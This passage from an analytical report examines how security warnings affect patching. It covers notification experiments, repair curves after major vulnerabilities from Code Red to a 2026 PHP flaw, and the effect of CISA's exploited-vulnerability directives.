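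Owners who opened the email but not the report still fixed the Git problem 24% of the time, compared with 13% for the control group. A short description was evidently enough for some of them, so the 5.8% of reports opened in the earlier experiment probably underestimates how many people learned of the problem.

To learn why some owners read the full report but did nothing, the researchers wrote again to 360 of them, all with WordPress sites, and 15 replied. Six saw no need to act, in some cases because they were about to abandon WordPress. Three did not know about the original message, although somebody at their address had opened the report. Others were not responsible for the site's content, feared that an upgrade would break an add-on, had forgotten, or did not trust the sender. These replies identify some reasons for inaction, but there are too few to estimate how common each reason is.

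According to the sites' own records, owners who fixed the flaw after reading the report had last changed their site 60 days earlier on average, compared with 115 days for those who did not fix it. In the control group, owners who fixed the flaw and those who did not hardly differed. Warnings therefore seem to work mainly on owners who are already paying attention to their sites. Some of the inaction may also have been sensible, since an owner who plans to shut a site down soon has little to lose by leaving the flaw unfixed.

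The researchers then tried to reach unresponsive sites by letter, phone, contact form and social media, and none of these looked more promising than email. But this was a hard test, since everyone contacted had already ignored several emails or never received them.

### The sender and the wording

Researchers have also varied the message itself, with mostly small effects. Li's detailed emails did about 56% better than short ones after two days, but the advantage shrank over time and could have been chance. In the 2016 website experiment, Stock and colleagues later sent the full details to control sites that were still vulnerable, and WordPress owners in that group fixed fewer sites than owners who had received a link. That comparison was not random, because it covered only sites that were still unrepaired after a month, and the additional links may have set off spam filters. In the 2018 study,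 a friendly first message without technical content led more people to ask for the report than any other design, but the Git sites that received it had the lowest repair rate of the six designs. Digitally signing the emails to prove who sent them did not help.

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing HTTPS Misconfigurations at Scale*, ran a larger test on faults in website encryption, such as outdated settings or certificates (the files that prove a site's identity) that were about to expire. In the main round, in March 2018, they assigned about 21,000 sites to receive an email and 8,000 to a control group, and monitored them for 56 days. Google sent some of the emails through Search Console, a free service that site owners sign up for, and the University of California, Berkeley, sent the others to each site's publicly registered contact.

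For every fault, the gap between notified and control sites was less than ten percentage points. It made no detectable difference whether the email stressed harm to visitors or technical details, or whether the subject line was general or specific. Emails could have almost no effect on certificates about to expire, because 85 to 90% of control sites renewed them within two weeks.

Language also made no difference when Zeng and colleagues translated Google's messages into 39 languages. Li had found that German and Dutch translations did worse than English, and several recipients had taken a translated message from an American university for a fraud. Site owners presumably expect Google to write to them in their own language. The two results are compatible if a message's effect depends on whether it looks normal for its sender.

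Warnings sent in Google's name did not lead to detectably more repairs than the university's in a direct comparison, though a separate statistical model gave Google a slight edge. Recipients opened about 60% of Google's emails, roughly twice the share that Stock and colleagues had measured, and those who answered a survey trusted Google more than the university. The experiment could not separate the effect of the sender from that of the channel, because Google would not let the university use Search Console. It does show that many people can open a warning even when few act on it.

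Sites that had signed up for Search Console were also between 1.2 and 1.5 times as likely to fix three of the faults, whether or not anyone wrote to them. This affects how to read an earlier result in Li's dissertation, which used Google's records of 760,935 cases of hijacked websites. Owners whom Google contacted directly cleaned up more than 75% of the time, compared with 43% when Google only put a warning label in its search results. But Google could contact only owners who had signed up, and they would probably have cleaned up more often even without being contacted.

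The most striking recent result comes from postal mail. Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2021), in *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, looked up contact details by hand and wrote to the owners of 4,754 websites with a data protection fault. Chen and van der Ham-de Vos report that 76.3% fixed it after a letter and 33.9% after an email. The experiment also concerned trust, framing and support, so postal mail may not account for the whole gap. Sending the 2,660 letters was expensive. A fault that breaks data protection rules also exposes the owner to legal risk in a way that an old version of WordPress does not.

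Nobody has settled which sender or framing works best. Hennig, Veit and colleagues, in *I believe it's incredibly difficult to fight against this flood of spam*, write that earlier results on both were often inconsistent. They tested three senders and three framings on 581 compromised German websites. If they divided the sites evenly, each combination had about 65, enough to detect a large difference but not one of a few percentage points.

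### When ignoring the warning has a cost

*Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) described the repair rates in earlier randomized experiments as "modest to abysmal". The researchers, from Delft University of Technology, studied a stronger measure at a European internet provider with about two million home customers. Some of these customers had devices that attackers could use to flood others with traffic, similar to the amplifiers that Li's emails had failed to fix.

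The provider put some of these customers in quarantine, where nearly every web page they tried to visit led to an explanation of the problem. It sent others an email with the same information. When it ran out of capacity, it did nothing about the rest. The problem was fixed by 87% of quarantined customers, compared with 75% of those who got only the email and 53% of those who got no notice.

Quarantined customers could usually release themselves by filling in a form and pressing a button, whether or not they had fixed anything. Two thirds released themselves this way, and 86% of them had fixed the problem, nearly the same share as among customers helped by the provider's staff. So the quarantine may have worked largely because customers could not overlook it.

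This was a natural experiment, in which the provider's routine determined which customers were notified. Every Thursday, it notified customers from Wednesday's list of vulnerable devices. Some devices appeared on the list for only one day, often at a weekend, perhaps because a visitor had brought a laptop. Most of these ended up in the control group and were counted as fixed when they disappeared. Nearly 30% of customers who weren't notified appeared only once, compared with under 1% of those who were. Excluding all the customers who appeared only once lowers the control group's fix rate from 53% to about 33%. But some of them may have fixed their devices immediately, so the true rate is probably between the two.

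The provider's email did far better than the emails from strangers in the other experiments, even when measured against the uncorrected control rate. The provider was writing to its own customers at addresses they had supplied, which is closer to an ISAC writing to its members than anything else in these studies, although running a home router is very different from running a hospital's network. Quarantine has drawbacks. About 16% of notified customers would not change how they used their device, 11% complained about the disruption, and only a company that controls the connection can impose a quarantine.

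A deadline can also make a warning redundant. In 2018 the Chrome and Firefox browsers were about to stop trusting certificates from Symantec, so visitors to affected sites would see a full-page warning. Zeng and colleagues emailed the owners of 665 such sites and left 50 as a control. Between 30% and 40% of owners replaced their certificates in the few days before the emails went out, and about 88% of each group eventually did so. Fifty sites are too few to reveal a gain of several points, but the email cannot have mattered much compared with the prospect of losing visitors.

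### What random assignment can settle

The campaigns that Chen and van der Ham-de Vos collected had very different repair rates. In two from 2024, owners were notified mainly by email. About 30% of website owners dealt with malicious PDF files on their sites in one campaign, and 2.25% of operators repaired servers for internet-connected devices in the other. The review gives no control rates for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much the emails achieved.

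Subtracting the control rate makes the randomized results look more alike. An email from a stranger raised the share of owners who took action by 12.7 percentage points for Heartbleed, 10.4 for previously unknown website flaws and about 11 for exposed Git folders. Li also puts the best result in the 2016 experiment at about 11 points. The gain was between two and three points for WordPress and about zero for amplifiers. The studies ran for different periods and counted different things, so the agreement is partly luck. But it is fair to expect a gain of about ten points when the flaw is specific, the owner can fix it, and no automatic update is already fixing it.

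The experiments are close to conclusive that wording matters little, because several teams changed it in several ways and rarely gained more than a few percentage points. Bad addresses and spam filters clearly stop many notifications from reaching owners, so a channel with verified contacts has a large advantage. The evidence on the sender is thinner. Changing the name on an unsolicited email does little, but senders who already had a relationship with the recipient got stronger results. No experiment assigned those relationships at random.

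An ISAC's members have given it their addresses and expect to hear from it, so its warnings should reach more of their recipients than a university's do. Members have also shown by joining that they care about security, so more of them might act without a warning. An ISAC could test this with the Heartbleed design, writing to a random half of its members first and to the other half a week later. The delay would be hard to defend if attackers were already at work, and members who pay for prompt warnings might reasonably object.

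Capability warnings are even harder to test this way because they don't concern a particular machine. Every message in these experiments was about a specific flaw in a specific machine, which the researchers could scan again. Researchers could perhaps send a capability warning to a random half of a group of organizations and compare how quickly the two halves patch the next few flaws. But an important warning would probably be in the news, where the control group would read it too. The Heartbleed experiment had the same limitation. The bug had been public for three weeks before the first email went out, so the experiment could measure what a personal message adds to a public alarm, but not the effect of the alarm itself.

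## How fast systems were fixed after public alarms

Researchers cannot withhold a widely publicized warning from a control group, but they can count the vulnerable machines repeatedly after the alarm. Each count gives a remediation rate, the share of exposed systems that owners have fixed, removed or shielded by that date. A series of counts gives a repair curve, and researchers have drawn full or partial curves for several large alarms since 2001.

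### What a scan can and cannot see

ZMap, a tool that University of Michigan researchers released in 2013, can try all of the roughly 4.3 billion addresses in the internet's older addressing system from one computer in about 45 minutes. It sends each address a short message and notes which ones answer on the port, or numbered channel, that the software uses. A second program then tests the machines that answered. A crude test reads the version number that many servers include in their replies. A better test sends a request that repaired and unrepaired software handle differently. For Heartbleed, Durumeric and colleagues sent a malformed request that asked for no data. Repaired servers ignored it and vulnerable ones sent back meaningless filler, so the scan found the flaw without reading anybody's memory.

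Researchers can follow a fixed list of machines or count from scratch each time. With a fixed list, they can track each machine, but when one stops answering, its owner may have repaired it, switched it off or moved it to a new address. A fresh count includes vulnerable machines that have just come online, so the total can stay level while owners repair thousands.

Outside scans cannot reach machines behind a company's firewall, where payroll and patient records usually sit. A filter in front of an unrepaired server may block the scan's test along with the attack, so the server looks repaired. A test that only reads version numbers will list the same server as vulnerable, although the filter protects it. Address counts also don't match website counts, because one address can host thousands of small websites and a large site may use hundreds of addresses. Scanning firms handle these problems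 differently, and Lake (2026), in *Censys takes census of the Internet like no one else*, discusses why their counts for the same PHP flaws did not match.

Scans also don't show whether a vulnerable machine was patched or retired. If a company scraps an old server because its lease ran out, the count of vulnerable machines falls just as it would if the company had patched the server in response to the advisory.

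### Code Red: a deadline known to the hour

Microsoft published a fix for a flaw in its web server software on 18 June 2001. On 12 July a worm, later called Code Red, began to exploit the flaw. Moore, Shannon and Brown (2002), in *Code-Red*, found that an improved version of the worm infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours on 19 July.

The worm spread from the 1st to the 19th of each month, flooded a White House internet address with traffic from the 20th, and then lay dormant until the next month. Defenders who had read its code therefore knew that it would start spreading again at midnight Universal Time on 1 August, which was 8 p.m. on 31 July in Washington.

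On 30 July Microsoft, CERT/CC, the FBI's national warning center and several industry groups jointly appealed to owners to install the patch before the deadline. The appeal gave owners little more than a day, though the story was already in the news. On the curve used earlier, owners who fix half of their remaining vulnerable systems every 30 days would fix about 2% in that time.

From 24 July to 28 August, Moore and colleagues tested 10,000 machines a day, drawn at random from those infected on 19 July. They called the response before the deadline sluggish. The share of patched machines rose sharply, from 32% to 64%, only after the worm began to spread again. A second worm that used the same flaw, Code Red II, appeared on 4 August, so part of that rise was a response to a new attack.

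These figures probably make the appeal look weaker than it was. The sample included only machines that had gone a month without the patch, so it left out owners who acted in June. Many of the sampled machines belonged to households and small businesses, some of which did not know that their copy of Windows included a web server. Restarting an infected machine removed the worm but not the flaw, so an owner could easily think the problem was over.

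### Slapper: two bursts of repair

On 30 July 2002, OpenSSL's developers announced flaws that let a stranger take over a server. For *Security Holes... Who Cares?* (2003), Rescorla immediately listed vulnerable servers and tested each one regularly to see whether its administrator had installed the fix or used a workaround.

Two weeks after the announcement, more than two thirds of the servers were still vulnerable. Repairs slowed, then a second burst followed the appearance of the Slapper worm on 13 September. Because Rescorla tracked the same servers throughout, he could separate administrators who acted on the advisory from those who acted only after the worm. He found only weak predictors of which group an administrator would fall into.

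The decision rule from the theory section offers one explanation. An advisory raises the probability of attack somewhat, while a worm makes an attack almost certain, so an administrator who found the upgrade burdensome might reasonably have waited. But some of the late group may have missed the advisory and acted only when they heard about the worm. The two groups look the same in scan data because they made the same repair at the same time. The difference matters for warning channels because better delivery would help only the administrators who had missed the advisory.

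### Heartbleed: the easy step and the hard ones

Twelve years later, owners of important sites moved much faster, as they had to. Durumeric and colleagues found attempts to exploit Heartbleed less than 24 hours after its disclosure on 7 April 2014. All of the 100 most popular websites had patched within 48 hours. Two days after disclosure, when the researchers first scanned the million most popular sites, about 11% of those that offered encryption were still vulnerable. That share fell little after about two weeks and was still about 3% almost two months after disclosure. The notification experiment described earlier took place during this period of slow patching.

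An attacker might already have copied a server's secret key before the patch was installed, so the owner also had to create a new key, obtain a new certificate for it, and revoke the old certificate so that browsers would reject it. Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues (2014) checked these steps on popular sites in *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*. Within three weeks, about 93% of the sites had patched, but owners had replaced only about 27% of the vulnerable certificates and revoked about 13%.

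A site that skipped these steps remained open to impersonation until its old certificate expired, even though a scan for the flaw alone would have shown it as repaired. Revocations fell sharply at weekends, even just after the announcement, which suggests that people were doing the work by hand. Some owners may have decided revocation was not worth the trouble because several browsers did not reliably check for it. But replacing the key would still have protected future traffic, and most owners did not do that either.

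### BlueKeep: a warning from the NSA

BlueKeep was a flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows feature that lets people control a computer from elsewhere. Microsoft patched it on 14 May 2019 and warned that attackers could use it to build a worm. It also took the rare step of patching Windows XP, which it had stopped supporting five years earlier. On 28 May the researcher Robert Graham reported that a scan had found nearly a million vulnerable machines on the internet. On 4 June the US National Security Agency (NSA), which at the time seldom warned the public about software flaws, urged Windows users to patch.

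The security ratings firm BitSight counted about 973,000 vulnerable machines on 31 May, 806,000 on 2 July and 788,000 on 23 July. The total fell by 17% in the 32 days that included the NSA's warning, and by about 2% in the next 21 days. At June's pace the number would have halved in about four months, but at July's pace it would have taken nearly two years. Because no single half-life fits both periods, the smooth curve in the theory section greatly overestimates the decline in the later weeks.

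The counts began 17 days after the patch, so they leave out the owners who patched fastest. They also cannot isolate the NSA's contribution, because Microsoft issued a second appeal on 30 May, Graham's figure of a million was in the news, and there are no counts from before the patch to give an earlier trend to compare with June's. At most, the figures show that a modest fall coincided with several warnings issued close together.

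The predicted worm never appeared. In late October, decoy computers run by the researcher Kevin Beaumont began to crash because an attacker was clumsily using BlueKeep to install cryptocurrency-mining software. Many owners who had ignored five months of warnings were not harmed, and they may have concluded that they could put off acting on the next one too.

### Log4Shell: finding the flaw was the work

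Log4j is a free component that Java programs use to keep a log of events. Until its developers fixed it on 10 December 2021, an attacker could take over many of these programs by getting them to log a particular line of text, which could be typed into a chat box, for example. The internet company Cloudflare later found an attempt to do this dated 1 December.

A scanner could send the line of text and wait to see whether the server called back, but this worked only if the text reached a part of the program that logged it. Owners could not easily find Log4j by inspecting their software either. Wetter and Ringland (2021), in *Understanding the Impact of Apache Log4j Vulnerability*, counted more than 35,000 affected packages in the largest public store of Java components, about 8% of the total. Most contained Log4j only through other packages they used, often several layers down. The owner of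 a finished product might not have known that Log4j was inside and usually had to wait for the manufacturer to tell them.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts convened by the US Department of Homeland Security, examined the response to the Log4Shell flaw in *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). One cabinet department reported spending 33,000 hours on its response. Few organizations had an accurate list of the software they ran, and the board thought those with good inventories had responded most effectively. It called the flaw an "endemic vulnerability" and expected vulnerable copies to remain in systems for a decade or longer. It also found that attackers had exploited the flaw less than many experts predicted, but its information was incomplete because organizations had no general duty to report attacks.

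The best repair figures come from inside company networks. The security firm Tenable, which tests its customers' machines, reported that one machine in ten was vulnerable in December 2021 and one in forty by October 2022. Yet 72% of organizations still had at least one vulnerable machine, which may be all an attacker needs. The flaw had come back on 29% of vulnerable machines after a complete repair, presumably because someone reinstalled an old program or restored an old copy. Outside scans that count each repair only once would miss these recurrences.

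### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The first repairs for PHP2Shell came before the public alarm. Cornelißen (2026), in *KI findet PHP-Lücke, BSI rät zum Abschalten*, reports that Calif found the flaws with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, describes months of private work to get fixes to the largest web hosts before the release of 21 October. Whittaker credits this work with probably saving many servers and thinks the embargo "largely held". That is generous given the leak of 20 October, although the ten quiet weeks before it probably mattered most to the hosts. Websites on those hosts became safe without their owners having to read a warning, so a scan begun on 21 October would find fewer vulnerable sites than one run a few weeks earlier.

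After the leak, some owners shut down their systems to protect them. The BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency, raised its alert to the third level, orange, and advised anyone who could not patch at once to consider disconnecting. Cornelißen lists the Charité, Berlin's university hospital, as entirely offline, along with the Berlin police's online reporting service and government sites in Germany, Denmark, Finland, France and the Netherlands. Banks and airlines in Japan also took services offline (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says*). Many of the sites were back by the afternoon of 22 October (Becker, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). A scan during those two days would have shown a steep drop in vulnerable servers, but some of the servers taken offline might have come back unpatched.

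Owners who knew what their servers were running could fix them quickly. Deniz (2026), in *php2shell*, describes securing more than 300 websites in 24 hours, which was possible because an inventory already listed the PHP version on every server. Other owners looked for something easier than upgrading. Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, collected advice from that day, including two settings that reduced the risk. When somebody suggested that one such setting might be enough, a PHP developer replied that only upgrading would do. Owners who upgraded also had to restart PHP, which was easy to overlook. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) explains that processes already running would keep using the old code.

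Some owners had no ready-made fix to install. The PHP project made no official release for version 8.1 or older, but it published source code fixes for versions 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1, which had to be compiled before use. About 15% of the addresses in the scan described earlier, and possibly more, were on unsupported versions. The security analyst Adrian Sanabria noted that PHP also runs the control pages of old home routers, storage devices and office appliances, whose owners depend on the manufacturer for a fix. Sanabria rated these devices a low priority unless outsiders can reach them, which is sensible, but it means owners will leave many of them unpatched.

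Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* follows repairs across the internet by the PHP version each server reports, counting an upgrade when a server once seen on an affected version later reports a fixed one. A repaired server can still look vulnerable, because several distributors of Linux, the operating system on most web servers, add security fixes to an older version of PHP without changing its main version number. Servers that hide their version are either left out of the count or put in a separate category. A remediation rate for PHP is therefore much less certain than the one for Heartbleed, where researchers could test for the flaw itself.

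Attacks were easier to count than repairs, though observers disagreed about when they began. Amazon's sighting was on 17 October. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) dates the first suspicious request on its decoys to the evening of 20 October, about 16 hours before the fix. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) records related activity from the next morning, and CrowdSec first blocked a request two hours later, 24 minutes after it switched on the rule that could recognize one. Each firm could detect only what reached its own sensors, and only after it knew what to look for. Constantin reports that Cloudflare, which filters traffic for a large share of websites, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement and millions by the next day.

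Nearly all of the attempted attacks failed. The BSI's vice-president, Thomas Caspers, said the agency had expected attackers to move much faster. CrowdSec found that half of the 1,187 addresses that tried the attack in the first five days sent only one request, although the known methods need several. By then CrowdSec was seeing about 130 new addresses a day, with no sign of growth. By contrast, the number of addresses attacking React2Shell, another widely publicized flaw, grew 27-fold between its second and sixth days.

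Decoy servers provided proof that the attack could work. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that Adel Karimi, a researcher at the AI company Perplexity, had recorded 35 successful break-ins on decoys by 26 October. Karimi had set up these servers to make the attack easy, so the results do not show how often it would succeed elsewhere. Two days later GreyNoise recorded its first two break-ins, both by the same attacker. Many other decoys, including OffSeq's, only imitate a server and cannot be broken into, so the lack of recorded break-ins on them is not evidence of safety.

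As of 26 October, nobody had publicly confirmed a break-in using PHP2Shell at a real organization. The research group Unit 42 had linked it to one attack on a European government agency but then withdrawn the claim. The danger had not passed, though, because the security firm Trail of Bits had an unreleased exploit that its chief executive said worked on ordinary servers.

Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked in December whether October had been a real emergency or an overreaction. The lack of known victims does not settle the question, because site owners had to decide on 21 October with what they knew then. They knew of a severe flaw, a leak and attacks in progress, and Constantin reports that one researcher's team built a working exploit in less than a day. Those facts justified closing a public information site for a day, which would do little harm. The decision was much harder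 for hospitals, because patients may have needed the services that went down with the website.

### What the curves share, and what they cannot prove

In every case with a usable repair curve, some owners acted within days or weeks and the rest followed slowly or not at all. Owners did the part that one command could finish, such as installing a patch. They often left the parts that needed a search, a decision or somebody else's help, such as replacing certificates, finding hidden copies of Log4j, or upgrading an unsupported system. Repairs surged again after Code Red returned and after Slapper appeared, which shows that some late owners could have acted sooner.

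| Alarm | Patch published | First known attack or attempt | Time to exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | 18 June 2001 | 12 July 2001 | 24 days |
| Slapper | 30 July 2002 | 13 September 2002 | 45 days |
| Heartbleed | 7 April 2014 | 8 April 2014 | 1 day |
| BlueKeep | 14 May 2019 | 23 October 2019 | 162 days |
| Log4Shell | 10 December 2021 | 1 December 2021 | −9 days |
| PHP2Shell | 21 October 2026 | 17 October 2026 | −4 days |

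In 2001 and 2002, even a slow owner had several weeks to patch. Attackers were trying to exploit Log4Shell and PHP2Shell before the patches were public. BlueKeep is an exception to the trend because it was hard to exploit reliably. PHP2Shell was too, which is probably why owners got more time than the table implies. Better observation also explains part of the apparent change, since far fewer decoy systems were running in 2002 and a careful attacker who came before the worm may have gone unnoticed.

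None of these curves alone shows that an advisory caused repairs, because some machines update themselves and others disappear for unrelated reasons. Owners of old Windows machines could plausibly have been retiring 30% of them a year in 2019, since Microsoft was about to end support for the most common affected versions. At that rate, about 3% of the machines vulnerable to BlueKeep would have disappeared in the 32 days to 2 July even without a warning, and about 2% in the next 21 days. The 3% is a small part of the 17% decline that BitSight measured, but the 2% is nearly all of July's decline.

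When the repair rate changes sharply, the timing can help identify the cause. Slapper appeared 45 days after the advisory, when repairs had slowed, so the second burst of repairs almost certainly came from the worm or the news about it. It is also hard to believe that all of the 100 largest websites would have patched Heartbleed within two days through ordinary maintenance. But the patch, the advisory and the headlines usually arrive within hours of one another, so scans cannot show how much each one contributed.

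## Government orders compared with government advice

The KEV list avoids part of the problem with scans, because everyone can read a new entry on the same day but only federal civilian agencies are ordered to act on it. If those agencies fix the flaw faster than other organizations do, the order may be the reason.

### How a flaw gets on the list

CISA's list of exploited flaws began in November 2021 with *BOD 22-01*, a binding operational directive. The Department of Homeland Security can by law give such orders to federal civilian agencies. A flaw qualifies for the list only if it has a public catalog number, reliable evidence shows that attackers have used it, and it has a clear remedy, such as an update from the manufacturer.

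CISA's analysts accept a manufacturer's word that its product is under attack. When a researcher or security firm reports attacks, the analysts meet them to review the evidence, and when attacks are reported in the news, they trace the claim to its source. If doubts remain, they leave the flaw out of the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog and make an internal note. According to Edwards (2024), in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog*, a study for BitSight, a failed attack counts as evidence, but scanning for vulnerable machines or demonstrating the flaw in a laboratory does not.

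The 2021 directive gave agencies two weeks to repair a listed flaw, or six months if its catalog number dated from before 2021. Edwards found that CISA mostly set three-week deadlines from the spring of 2022. An agency that cannot make the repair must take the system off its network, and CISA grants no waivers. But CISA did not penalize agencies that missed a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. Agencies only had to report their progress.

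CISA can also issue an emergency directive about a single urgent threat. It issued one for Log4Shell on 17 December 2021, a week after the fix, and gave agencies until 23 December to deal with their exposed systems.

CISA (2021) "strongly recommends" the same list to businesses and state and local governments. Several security products now mark listed flaws automatically, so many companies follow the list without reading it.

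The evidence rule requires an attack, so a listing always comes too late for at least one target. When CISA introduced the list, it reported that attackers had used fewer than 4% of all known flaws, but that 42% of those were in use on the day of disclosure and half within two days. A two-week deadline could therefore help only the agencies that attackers had not yet reached.

### Agencies and everyone else

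Edwards used BitSight's 2023 scans of 1.4 million organizations, which could detect 195 of the listed flaws from outside. About 35% had at least one. The median time to repair a listed flaw was 174 days, compared with 621 days for other flaws. Both medians account for flaws that were still open when the study ended.

Overall, organizations repaired about 40% of listed flaws by CISA's deadline, which was not legally binding on most of them. Federal agencies did better than the others by about 15 percentage points on average, a relative gain of 63%. Help Net Security's *Critical vulnerabilities take 4.5 months on average to remediate* gives the relative gain as 56%, but that is Edwards's figure for only critical flaws with a one-week deadline.

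CISA made its own comparison using data from a service that scans organizations' systems from outside. *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000*, by Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley, reports that the share of listed flaws that stayed exposed for 45 days or more fell much further among federal agencies than among the state, local and critical infrastructure bodies that had signed up for scanning.

| Measure | Federal agencies (ordered) | Others (advised) |
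|---|---|---|
| Critical flaws with a one-week deadline, repaired on time (Edwards) | 53.6% | 34.2% |
| Fall in share of listed flaws exposed for 45 days or more (Goldstein and colleagues) | 72% | 31% |

Even under orders, then, agencies missed the deadline for nearly half of the critical flaws that CISA considered most urgent.

Newer figures do not separate agencies from other organizations. CyberScoop reports that the more than 13,000 organizations in Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches fully repaired 26% of listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median repair took 43 days, up from 32. Those medians are much shorter than BitSight's, but they presumably include only completed repairs. They also draw on data from the security firm Qualys (Abbasi, 2026, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*), whose scanning customers are probably more careful than average.

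Organizations had more to repair in 2025 because CISA added 245 flaws to the list, up from 185 in 2024, by the security firm Cyble's count. The decline from 38% to 26% therefore does not mean that defenders now ignore the list.

### Whether the order made the difference

CISA overstated the effect of its list when it cited a 3.5-fold difference in repair speed between listed and unlisted flaws, the same ratio as in Edwards's study. Nearly 60% of the listed flaws in the study were critical, compared with 30% of the others, and owners repair critical flaws sooner whether or not CISA lists them. The ratio was 2.6 among critical flaws and 1.8 among high-severity flaws, and there was almost no difference among medium-severity flaws.

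The rest of the gap could come from the attacks themselves, since a flaw under attack also gets headlines and urgent messages from the manufacturer. The study found that owners repaired flaws used by ransomware gangs about 2.5 times as fast as other listed flaws, which favors this explanation. CISA didn't begin publishing which flaws those were until October 2023, so for most of the year owners must have learned it elsewhere or responded to something else about the flaws.

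Comparing agencies with other organizations is more informative, because both face the same listed flaws and much the same news. The main rival explanation for the 15-point difference is resources. Edwards found that larger organizations repaired listed flaws faster, and federal agencies tend to be large. The study did not compare agencies with companies of similar size, so some of the difference probably reflects size rather than the order.

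CISA's figures are less open to that objection, because having more staff should affect an agency's starting point more than its rate of improvement. The share of flaws that agencies left exposed for 45 days or more fell to 28% of its original level, whereas it would have fallen only to 69% if agencies had improved just as much as the other bodies CISA scanned.

But many agencies had blocked the internet addresses from which CISA scans, according to IANS Research's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026). If some of those blocks went up between 2021 and 2023, flaws would have disappeared from CISA's data without anyone repairing them. CISA also gave agencies a dashboard that highlighted listed flaws, so part of their improvement may have come from better information.

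The order most likely raised on-time repair by less than 15 percentage points. That is similar to the gain of about ten points from a good email in the notification experiments, although those experiments counted owners who took any action and BitSight counted flaws repaired by a deadline. CISA can repeat the order for hundreds of flaws without having to find anyone's address, which is a clear advantage over email.

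### Warnings to named owners

CISA also contacts individual organizations, most of which it cannot command. Under its Ransomware Vulnerability Warning Pilot (RVWP), it looks for internet-connected devices with flaws that ransomware gangs commonly use. Regional staff then phone or email the owner with the device's make, model and internet address, how CISA found the flaw, and what to do about it.

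CISA sent 1,754 of these notices in 2023, and in 852 cases (49%), later scans indicated that the owner had patched the device, shielded it or taken it offline. *Cyber Hygiene Helps Organizations Mitigate Ransomware-Related Vulnerabilities* (Radesky, Kennelley and Marquardt) reports these figures without a control group and does not say how long CISA waited before checking. About 60% of the notices went to health care organizations and government bodies (including schools).

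BitSight's data allow a rough guess at how many flaws owners would have repaired without the notices. The median repair time for critical listed flaws was 137 days. On the smooth curve from the theory section, owners would have repaired about 14% of such flaws within 30 days and about 37% within 90. The notices may therefore have added 12 to 35 percentage points. Even 12 points would match the effect in the email experiments, and a phone call from a government official could plausibly do better than an email from a stranger.

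A second program warned organizations that criminals were already inside their networks and preparing to lock or steal data. CISA had sent more than 4,300 of these notices by August 2025 and estimated that they might have prevented $9 billion in damage, according to DeGrazia in *CISA's Pre-Ransomware Notification and You*. That is about $2.1 million a notice, while Radesky and colleagues cite an average recovery cost of $1.85 million per ransomware attack. At that cost, the estimate would be too high even if every notice had stopped an attack. It may be based on a higher cost per attack, but it is better read as an upper limit.

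These warnings had an advantage over the others in this section because the harm was imminent and the recipient was the intended victim. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the program had warned at least 60 foreign governments of attacks on organizations in their countries. But it depended heavily on David Stern, who led it. He resigned on 19 December 2025 after the Department of Homeland Security ordered him to move to another agency in Boston or leave, Utility Dive reports. Personal contacts can make a warning channel fast, but they may be lost when the person who made them leaves.

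### Shorter deadlines after June 2026

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave CISA 30 days to issue directives speeding up the defense of civilian agencies and also dealt with access to frontier AI models. CISA issued *BOD 26-04* (2026) eight days later, saying that attackers' use of AI might shorten the time between a patch and the first attack.

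Under the directive, the deadline for fixing a flaw depends on whether the affected system is open to the public internet, whether the flaw is on the KEV list, whether an attacker can automate every step of the attack, and whether success gives the attacker total or partial control. In the most dangerous cases, agencies have three days and must also check the system for signs that somebody has already broken in. Other deadlines run up to 60 days, and some repairs can wait for the next major upgrade, according to the law firm blog Inside Government Contracts.

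CISA sharply shortened some deadlines and relaxed others. At one large agency it analyzed, 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for an upgrade, Paubox reports. This is a sensible response to the Verizon figures, since organizations that cannot repair every flaw should choose carefully which ones to repair. It could go wrong, because a flaw that CISA considers hard to exploit automatically today may be easy for next year's AI model to exploit. The deadlines change when the answers to the four questions change, but someone has to notice the new answers in time.

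A patching deadline cannot prevent attacks that come before the patch. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* examined 52 prominent flaws with full timelines, and attackers had used half of them before public disclosure. Organizations repaired 88% of the 52 more slowly than attackers exploited them. Because attackers had exploited all of these flaws, the figures are a poor guide to ordinary ones, but they are relevant to the KEV list, which also consists of exploited flaws. The requirement to check for break-ins may therefore matter as much as the three-day deadline.

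CISA's order on the PHP flaws is an example of the new pace. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a deadline of 29 October, eight days after the patch. If the three-day limit applied, CISA listed the flaws on 26 October. By then security firms had been reporting attempted attacks for five days, so agencies that had followed the news did not need the order. The delay suggests that CISA wanted stronger evidence than attempts on decoys.

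The directive also affects companies that supply the agencies. Within a week, FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for government use, told suppliers to adopt matching rules by 7 December 2026 (FedRAMP, 2026). Advice may therefore have become a contract condition for companies that sell to the government. No figures have been published yet on whether agencies are meeting the shorter deadlines.

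CISA used a general claim about AI to change the schedule for every flaw. It could not have put an AI model on the KEV list, because a capability has no CVE number and no patch. This is the closest any agency has come to giving an order based on a capability warning, and it worked administratively because CISA already had the list, the deadlines and the power to change them.

### Tornado warnings and the price of false alarms

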